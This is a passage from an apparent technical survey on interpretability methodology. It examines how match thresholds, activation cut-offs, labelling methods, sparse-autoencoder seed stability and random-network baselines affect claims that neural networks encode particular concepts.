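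Merging tags also makes chance matches more common. If the 40% of words that are nouns divide equally among four fine tags, two random words share one of those tags with probability 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. After the four tags are merged into one, the probability is 0.16. For clusters of 20 words, both probabilities are tiny, so the increase from 13% to 42% mostly reflects clusters that mix related tags.

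The appropriate tag level depends on the claim. Coarse tags can support the claim that BERT separates nouns from verbs, but the claim that it separates singular from plural nouns requires fine tags. An analyst who chooses the level after seeing both match rates can present the same clusters as strong or weak evidence that BERT encodes grammar.

### Thresholds and tagging errors

A threshold of 100% would be too strict, because the tags themselves contain errors. Sajjad and colleagues tagged their text with a classifier that is 96.7% accurate for parts of speech. If the errors are independent, a cluster of 20 nouns has a 51% chance of receiving 20 correct tags. Its chance of passing rises to 86% with a 95% threshold, which allows one error, and to 97% with a 90% threshold, which allows two.

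The taggers' errors may not be independent of the clusters, however, because both teams trained taggers based on BERT to label the words they used to evaluate BERT's clusters. If BERT represents an unusual noun much like a verb, the tagger may label it a verb and the clustering may group it with verbs, so the error would count as agreement. Tags from people, or from a tagger with a different design, would avoid this.

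The threshold also affects small and large clusters differently. A cluster of fewer than ten words can contain no exceptions at either 90% or 95%, while a cluster of 10 to 19 words can contain one at 90% but none at 95%. Durrani and colleagues report that their patterns were consistent at lower and higher thresholds. This supports their conclusion that further training for sentiment analysis removes part-of-speech clusters from the upper layers, but the match rates can still change with the threshold.

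### Activation cut-offs in image models

Network Dissection, a 2017 method for labelling neurons in image classifiers, uses a score that penalises low precision and low recall together. It relies on images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. For each neuron, it selects the locations where the activation exceeds a cut-off and compares them with the marked pixels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, write the overlap score as

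$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{x} |M(x) \cap S(x,L)|}{\sum_{x} |M(x) \cup S(x,L)|},$$

where M(x) is the set of selected pixels in image x and S(x,L) is the set that people marked with label L. IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. The neuron receives the label with the highest score.

By convention, the cut-off keeps only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, which limits how high its intersection over union (IoU) with a concept can be. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a neuron whose strongest activations all fall on that concept can have an IoU of at most 0.005/0.10, or 0.05. In the image classifier ResNet18, the labels from Network Dissection had an average IoU of 0.05. Such low scores come partly from the cut-off, so they don't necessarily mean that the labels are poor.

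La Rosa and colleagues argue that the strongest activations show only part of what a neuron does. They used k-means to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best label in each range. A label could combine up to three concepts, as in "black OR blue OR grey". They called a label unspecialised if it was one of the default labels that the method also returns when activations are random.

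| Activation range | Average IoU | Share of unspecialised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest activation range has the highest overlap but the least informative labels. Large regions often overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.16/0.64, or 0.25. An analyst who compared the ranges by IoU alone would conclude that the lowest activations are the easiest to interpret.

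The cut-off also affects which kinds of concept are chosen as labels. When La Rosa and colleagues widened the selection from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They argue that area can't fully explain this, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average. They attribute it to neurons responding to different concepts at different strengths. For example, one neuron's labels were all about streets but became more specific as the activation rose, while another's were more varied and included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

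Setting the weaker activations in any one of the three middle ranges to zero changed between 11.6% and 12.9% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 12.9% for activations above the usual cut-off (the top 0.5%). This is good evidence against ignoring the weaker activations, but each middle range probably contains far more activations than the top 0.5% does, so a single weak activation probably matters less than a single strong one.

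The activation range also affects how many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. An earlier study that used only the highest activations put the figure at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and put it at about 85%. Some increase was inevitable, because a neuron now needed related labels in every range to count as consistent. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgments are subjective.

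### Cut-offs on similarity scores

CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron most. Its score for a word c and a neuron k is

$$\text{sim}(c,k) = \log \mathbb{E}[p(c \mid B_k)] - \lambda \log p(c),$$

where B_k is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The left-hand term is high when the word fits those images. The other term lowers the score of words that fit most images, and a larger λ therefore favours more specific labels. Every neuron gets a best word, however poor the fit, so the analyst needs a cut-off below which a neuron counts as uninterpretable.

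*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) varied this cut-off for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The number of interpretable neurons necessarily fell as the cut-off rose. But at most values, earlier layers had more neurons for textures and later layers had more for objects and scenes. At very high values, some layers had no interpretable neurons left to compare.

The sweep supports the claim about layers much better than any claim about the number of interpretable neurons. Khan and colleagues also designed a training method that encourages neurons to represent diverse concepts. It raised the number of interpretable neurons in one layer from about 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but lowered it from about 544 to 361 in ResNet-50. The sweep covered only an ordinary ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether these differences would hold at other cut-offs.

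Researchers can't simply reuse a cut-off from one labelling method for another, because the scores have different scales. Changing the method can also change the labels. When Khan and colleagues replaced CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection, one neuron's label changed from a texture to "amphitheatre", although the broad patterns during training were the same.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to compare four vision transformers. An earlier user study had suggested a cut-off score of 0.16 for counting a neuron as a match, but the paper used the average score in each layer instead, because scores depend on the test images and the list of candidate words. Roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer of every model met this cut-off.

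Using the average score as the cut-off works well for comparing what kinds of concepts the neurons represent, since each model contributes a similar number of neurons. But it can't show that one model has more interpretable neurons than another, because if every score in a layer rose by 0.1, the average would rise too and the same neurons would pass. This cut-off was about 0.17 for three of the models and 0.21 for DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would stand out as having more concepts.

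Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that their findings about categories and further training stay the same with a fixed cut-off. Their main conclusion, that early layers represent colours and later ones objects, therefore seems fairly safe, but a ranking of the models by number of concepts would depend on the choice of cut-off. Researchers who match SAE latents from two training runs also have to choose a cut-off, and often require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

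### Labels from people

Human annotators can recognise concepts that no reference list contains, but they also need a standard for what counts as meaningful. The annotators in the 2022 BERT study accepted 243 of 279 clusters (87%). The sampling error on that rate is about four percentage points either way, so the choice of standard is the larger source of uncertainty.

The reported agreement of 0.61 is a Fleiss κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

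$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The observed agreement, P_o, was 91.7%. Because the annotators accepted most clusters, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is about 79%, so κ is much lower than P_o.

Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the consolidated answer, not with the other annotators. The consolidated answer came from those same annotators, so the κ of 0.61 overstates how well they agreed. If the consolidated answer was the majority vote, at most one of the three annotators could differ from it on any cluster. Each differed from it on about 8.3% of clusters, so any two would disagree on about 16.6%, and κ between them would be only about 0.2. That κ could be higher if the annotators settled their disagreements another way, such as by discussion.

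Annotators also judged whether a cluster would still be meaningful after merging it with its nearest neighbour in the tree. They said yes for 142 of 187 pairs (75.9%). This fits the view that BERT groups words in a hierarchy, but it also means that asking whether clusters are meaningful does little to identify the right number of them. Including random word groups without telling the annotators would show how readily they find meaning. In the study of neuron 221 described earlier, annotators found patterns in 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences.

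### Labels from language models

Language models can label far more concepts than people can, but an analyst still has to check the labels. In the method of Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, the score is the correlation between a latent's real activity a_t on each token t and the activity s_t that a language model predicts from the description:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

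where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it.

The score can depend heavily on the test text. Suppose a latent has an activity of 10 on names of ice-hockey teams, 5 on other sports words and 0 elsewhere, and the language model describes it as "names of ice-hockey teams". On five team names and five unrelated words, the description predicts the activity perfectly and scores 1. If the analyst adds ten other sports words, for which the description wrongly predicts 0, the score falls to 0.82. Testing only on the strongest activations would miss these errors, much as Network Dissection's cut-off excludes a neuron's weaker activations.

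A description can also be too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to ice-hockey teams but is described as "sports words", and the language model has to use that description to decide which of 20 words activate it. If ten are ice-hockey teams and ten have nothing to do with sport, the model gets all 20 right. If the other ten are football teams, it wrongly accepts them all and its accuracy drops to 50%. Tests that use random words or latents as the wrong answers, like the five-candidate test of Einstein's latent and others described earlier, can therefore give vague descriptions high scores.

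The score also depends on the language model. A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the description is wrong, or that the model made poor predictions from a good description. Giving the same description to a second model, or to a person, would help distinguish these explanations.

To report the share of interpretable latents, an analyst has to choose a cut-off score. In the dictionary described earlier, the latent for the letter W scored 0.55, so it counts as interpretable at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.6. Reporting the full distribution of scores avoids this choice, but the distribution still depends on the test text and the language model.

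## Does the same analysis find the same concepts when it is run again?

Ward clustering is deterministic, so running it twice on the same activations gives the same clusters. An SAE starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can learn different dictionaries. The measured difference between them depends on the criterion for counting two latents as the same, which the analyst must also choose.

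### Pairing the latents of two runs

Latents have no natural order. Latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,403 in another, so an analyst has to pair them before comparing anything. The simplest rule gives each latent in run A the most similar latent in run B, measured by the cosine between their directions:

$$\text{best}_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{A}, \mathbf{d}_j^{B})$$

Under this rule, several latents in A can share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity:

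$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{A}, \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^{B})$$

Suppose one run has the latents "river" and "lake", another has P and Q, and the cosines are these:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| River | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lake | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both latents with P. The Hungarian algorithm pairs "river" with Q and "lake" with P because that gives a higher total similarity (1.4) than the alternative (1.0). With a match threshold of 0.7, both latents count as recurring under best match, but only "lake" does under the Hungarian algorithm, even though "river" is closer to P than "lake" is.

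Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, applied both rules and got almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

The analyst's choice of which vectors to compare matters more. Each latent has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction, which determines when it is active. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm separately on each kind, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

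The stricter rule can greatly lower the share of latents that count as found again. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% passed the rule of Paulo and Belrose.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The best match among F random directions therefore has a cosine of roughly

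$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}},$$

which is about 0.16 for 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.7 is more than four times as high.

Learned directions aren't spread evenly, so this estimate could be too low. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries. The rotation preserves the angles between directions within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

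However, a rotation would not reveal a direction that both dictionaries are biased towards. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) ran k-means on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but only 0.002 after centring. Two dictionaries can therefore look alike just because their directions are close to the average activation.

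Beating chance is also a low standard. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ a lot. In Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), *Position*, a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. This suggests that matched latents start to differ in meaning somewhere around the usual threshold, but the top group covers too wide a range of cosines to show whether pairs at 0.7 are as similar as pairs at 0.95.

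*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents are interchangeable. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations of an image model, recorded the change in the model's output, and then did the same with the latent's partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners.

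The same error measured at the SAE's own layer, before the change passes through the rest of the model, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activity agrees perfectly and r takes its best value, the error can't fall below 1 − c². At c = 0.7 that is 0.51, about twice the limit, and a pair needs a cosine of at least 0.87 to pass. Li found that the error at the layer predicted the result at the output well, with at most 1.3% of pairs misjudged in any setting on the first test images. A match at 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that one latent can stand in for another.

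Concepts may be easier to reproduce in language models. Li trained SAEs on only 4,000 images, and in one setting about 550 latents were active per token. Lim and colleagues used Pythia-70M and found that the activity of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent's correlation with its second-best match was close to zero. They didn't test whether the matched latents have the same effect on the model.

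### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would appear in none of them (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some latents must recur much more reliably than others. Many of the latents found only once had accurate descriptions, so a single run misses concepts that an analyst would have accepted.

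Gerasimov and colleagues measured this reliability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted the other runs, X_i, in which latent i had a decoder match of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Of the latents, 52% were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%).

The average of 0.75 is comparable to the 42% in the earlier study, because the average chance of recurring equals the expected share of matches between two runs. Several settings differed:

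| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward network | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching rule | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 |
| Average share with a match | 42% | 75% |

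Differences in model and size can't explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, and 57% of the latents at layer 7 were stable, meaning that each recurred in at least 95% of runs. Latents at that layer therefore recurred in at least 54% of runs on average. Training length doesn't explain the gap either, because both teams found that longer training increases agreement, yet the SAEs with the lower figure were trained for longer. The matching rule is the most likely cause of the remaining difference, although where the activations were read and the number of active latents may also contribute.

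Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the cosine threshold left fewer stable latents and more unstable ones in every type of SAE. The ranking of the types did not change, so it is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. The study also reports 52% stable latents in one comparison and 45% in another for what appears to be the same setting, possibly because the number of runs differed.

### Size, sparsity and architecture

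Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform trend. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported its trend as a general finding.

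The evidence on sparsity is more consistent. Both teams found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active. In GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. Lim and colleagues report a much steeper drop in Pythia-70M, from 64% with 64 active latents to 3% with 256. In the 256-latent setting, 69% of latents never activated, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

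Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, as described earlier, argue that many public SAEs are too sparse. Allowing more active latents may stop the dictionary from blending concepts, but it may also make the result harder to reproduce. Song and colleagues expect agreement between runs to fall with either too few or too many active latents. If so, the most reproducible setting could still be too sparse or too dense to be correct.

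Studies disagree about which SAE architecture gives more consistent results across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung report a suggestion that the proportion of latents that never activate may explain part of the conflict. In the standard SAEs of Song and colleagues, many latents were rarely active and lowered the average agreement. An analyst who excludes rare latents could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who includes them.

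Results from two other studies agree with Paulo and Belrose's. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. For an image model, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report in *Archetypal SAE* average matched cosines of 0.71 and 0.54 for the same two types. On balance, ReLU SAEs seem more reproducible but reconstruct activations less accurately. In GPT-2, the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE 89%.

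### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent that fails to recur may be an accident of one run. Another possibility is that both runs found the same region of activation space and divided it differently. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run has latents in the directions

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

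These are also perpendicular and span the same space. But the highest cosine between any latent in one run and any latent in the other is 0.67, so no latent recurs at a threshold of 0.7, although all of them do at 0.65.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as they did of the original run's. The team also built artificial data with 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

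The artificial data show that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. A region that size captures a good part of almost any set of directions, and an analyst can't determine which concepts it contains just from knowing that two runs share it.

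Individual unstable latents have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents, using four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the unstable group slightly reduced explained variance and barely changed the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable group had a much larger effect on both.

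The stable and unstable latents also had different labels. Among latents with accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. A second run is therefore more important for a claim that a network has a concept for words beginning with "Tro" than for a claim that it has one for expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

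### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 SAEs takes more compute than most projects have. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur, using six statistics that take little compute. The most informative was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, a classifier using all six statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The figure was 82% with crowding alone and 61% with activation frequency alone, which Song and colleagues had linked to consistency.

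Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but would have more freedom in a crowded region. They favor the explanation that crowded regions hold important concepts that always attract several latents, while isolated latents more often result from chance in the starting weights. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only whether crowding predicts recurrence, not why.

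The classifier's task was also easier than an analyst's would be, because the team excluded latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the team rescaled the statistics for that model, after which it ranked 77% of pairs correctly. The classifier could help flag doubtful latents, but it needs to be checked on each new model family.

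### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Agreement between runs is weak evidence if the runs were set up in a way that made them likely to agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and their success probably depended partly on the shared seed.

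A shared start may also affect the results of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference's at 25 million tokens.

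In two of the study's three published examples, however, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (number 2,782, in one case). With thousands of latents, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds might agree even less.

The clearest case is the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues designed to make dictionaries reproducible. They computed 32,000 k-means centres, the rows of a matrix C, and built the dictionary D from them:

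$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of the centres plus a small correction from Λ. On the image model DINOv2, the average matched cosine rose from 0.54 with a TopK SAE to 0.93 with this method, while the variance explained stayed at about 89%. Older methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation were equally consistent but explained only 55% to 67%.

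Brzozowski and Chung traced this improvement to how the dictionaries were initialised. Every archetypal run started with the same k-means centres as its dictionary, so the distance between runs was zero before training, and it stayed at zero in their replication. They then trained archetypal and ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M from random weights. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a latent to the nearest one in the other run was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

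They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where the runs start apart and move together. Fixing the starting weights makes a result repeatable, as publishing the seed does, but only stabilisation suggests that the data favour one dictionary over the alternatives. The criticism doesn't apply to the other advantages that Fel and colleagues report. For example, archetypal SAEs identified objects in image collages with about 95% accuracy, compared with about 82% for TopK SAEs.

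Most studies of seeds have a milder version of the problem. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed the starting weights but kept the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes runs easier to match, so changing the order too could reduce agreement further.

### Two remedies and their costs

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to the training loss. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of latents that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only latents still in use, and with the penalty about 90% of latents died. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest.

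Many of the surviving latents also had no valid description (115 of 300 sampled, compared with none without the penalty). Steering the model's output with the latents that did have one succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by choosing a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this directly, but they didn't train one.

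Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly higher on interpretability and on classification from a single latent, but lower on two measures of targeted intervention.

Pooling looks like the better remedy, although it requires several full training runs. It also tends to exclude latents that rarely recur, which could include those for real but uncommon concepts. Some of the selected latents drifted towards less recurrent directions after the further training, so even a dictionary built for stability needs retesting.

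### Should consistency be a goal?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency as an essential test of an SAE and routinely report a score for it. They propose the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. One reason they give is that labels are expensive and lose their value if the next run returns different latents. Another is that methods for steering a model or removing knowledge from it already assume that the latents they target are well defined.

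They also argue that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. But they tried several settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest score, so an analyst who tunes for something other than consistency should expect a lower score.

Their theoretical argument is that if the data have exactly k active features per input, and an SAE reconstructs them perfectly under a suitable condition on its dictionary, only one dictionary fits, apart from reordering and rescaling. The theorem requires a special set of

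$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, this number has more than 360 digits. It is a sufficient number, not a necessary one, and in a small artificial test TopK SAEs did well with far fewer examples than the formula requires. But real SAEs also leave errors in their reconstructions, so the theorem provides little assurance about language models.

Paulo and Belrose take the opposite view. They treat an SAE as one useful way to divide up activation space and don't expect it to list the features a model "truly" uses. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts recur. That is true, but their own artificial data show that runs can disagree even when the SAE recovers the true features well. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their matched latents, but two runs scored only 0.77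 when compared with each other. Each feature had several good latents, and different runs learned different ones.

Some conclusions may also hold when the latents are unstable. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that solve physical equations and reports an average matched cosine of only about 0.35 between SAE runs. Its measure of how localised causal effects are was still stable across retrained networks, but that is a different test from repeating the SAE on one network.

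How much consistency an analyst needs therefore depends on the claim. If SAE latents are used to help detect spam, the relevant test is accuracy on new messages, and it doesn't matter whether another seed would give different latents. To claim that a network has a particular concept, the analyst needs the latent to recur in runs with different starting weights, ideally with the same effect on the model's output. Even four extra runs are informative, since a latent with a 50% chance of recurring in each run would appear in all four about 6% of the time.

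## What does the same analysis find in an untrained network or in random data?

A concept that recurs in every run may still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can check this by removing something that ought to matter, such as the correct labels or the trained weights, and repeating the analysis. If the result hardly changes, the original result was weak evidence about whatever they removed.

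### Control tasks for probes

The idea of a control task comes from work on probes, the classifiers that predict a category from activations. A probe with enough parameters can learn a category from its training labels even if the network has learned little about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this goes. They gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept it for all occurrences of the word, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

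$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose two probes each tag 100 words. Probe A gets 95 real tags and 90 random tags right, and probe B gets 94 real tags and 60 random tags right. A is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points, compared with 34 for B. B's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information.

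Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random tags right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on real tags. The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, so that accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one of them.

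Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through layers with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so the trained layer added almost nothing to accuracy. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They conclude that words are harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe had to rely on other information there.

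*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a problem with control tasks. The best solution to one is a lookup table that stores each word's tag, whereas real tagging involves ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag.

The control score depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply the opposite change, with a control accuracy of 75.7% for the untrained network and 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. One possible reason is that their untrained network kept its trained word vectors.

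Selectivity is therefore good for comparing two probes on the same activations. It is less reliable for comparing two networks, because it can be higher for one network just because words are harder to identify from that network's activations. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, slightly overstates the case by treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property.

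### Equivalent baselines for clustering

A clustering algorithm can't memorise the tags as a powerful probe can, because it isn't given them. But the analyst then names the clusters by comparing each one with many tags and counting any match, which brings back some of the flexibility.

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the tags among the tokens and count the matches again. Another is to keep each token's tag and assign the tokens at random to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones. If the analyst counts tokens, the two tests are equivalent, because both pair tags with clusters at random. If human annotators judge the clusters instead, the analyst needs the random clusters, because there are no tags to shuffle.

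Both versions are as easy to beat as the random draws described earlier, even for a cluster that contains only one word. Suppose that 15% of tokens are names and a cluster contains ten occurrences of "Paris". After shuffling, the chance that at least nine of the ten carry the tag "name" is about three in ten million. The real cluster far exceeds chance, but this shows only that the network gives similar activations to occurrences of the same word.

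A stricter control task for clusters would give every distinct word one random tag. A cluster made up of ten occurrences of "Paris" would then be certain to match a tag, because all ten would share it. The match rate with these random tags shows how many of the real matches could come from clusters with only one or a few distinct words.

None of these baselines changes the network, so they can't show whether training matters. To test this, the analyst has to cluster the activations of a network with random weights and apply the same labels and match threshold.

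The BERT clustering studies report their main figures without comparing them to results from an untrained network or random data. Dalvi and colleagues report theirs only for the trained network, and Sajjad and colleagues compare seven trained models with one another.

An untrained BERT would probably not produce random clusters, because two occurrences of a word start from the same vector, and words that share a piece, such as a common ending, start close together. Words with the same ending often share a part of speech, so some of the part-of-speech matches might appear without training. The published figures are not enough to determine how many.

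### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

| Version | Weights of the layers | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, word vectors kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
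| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained vectors |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before training | The model's vectors before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise for every token |

In the noise control, a word has a different vector each time it occurs, so the input contains no consistent information about words. The researchers expected interpretability scores in this control to be at chance level.

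A language model described 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, then used each description to judge whether other pieces of text had the right tokens marked. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Standard measures such as explained variance showed a broadly similar pattern. The results held when the team changed the size and sparsity of the SAEs for Pythia-160M, and when they used ten times as much training data for two of the models.

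The interpretability score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs that kept only 4 active latents explained clearly less variance, but their interpretability scores stayed similar.

The latents themselves did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

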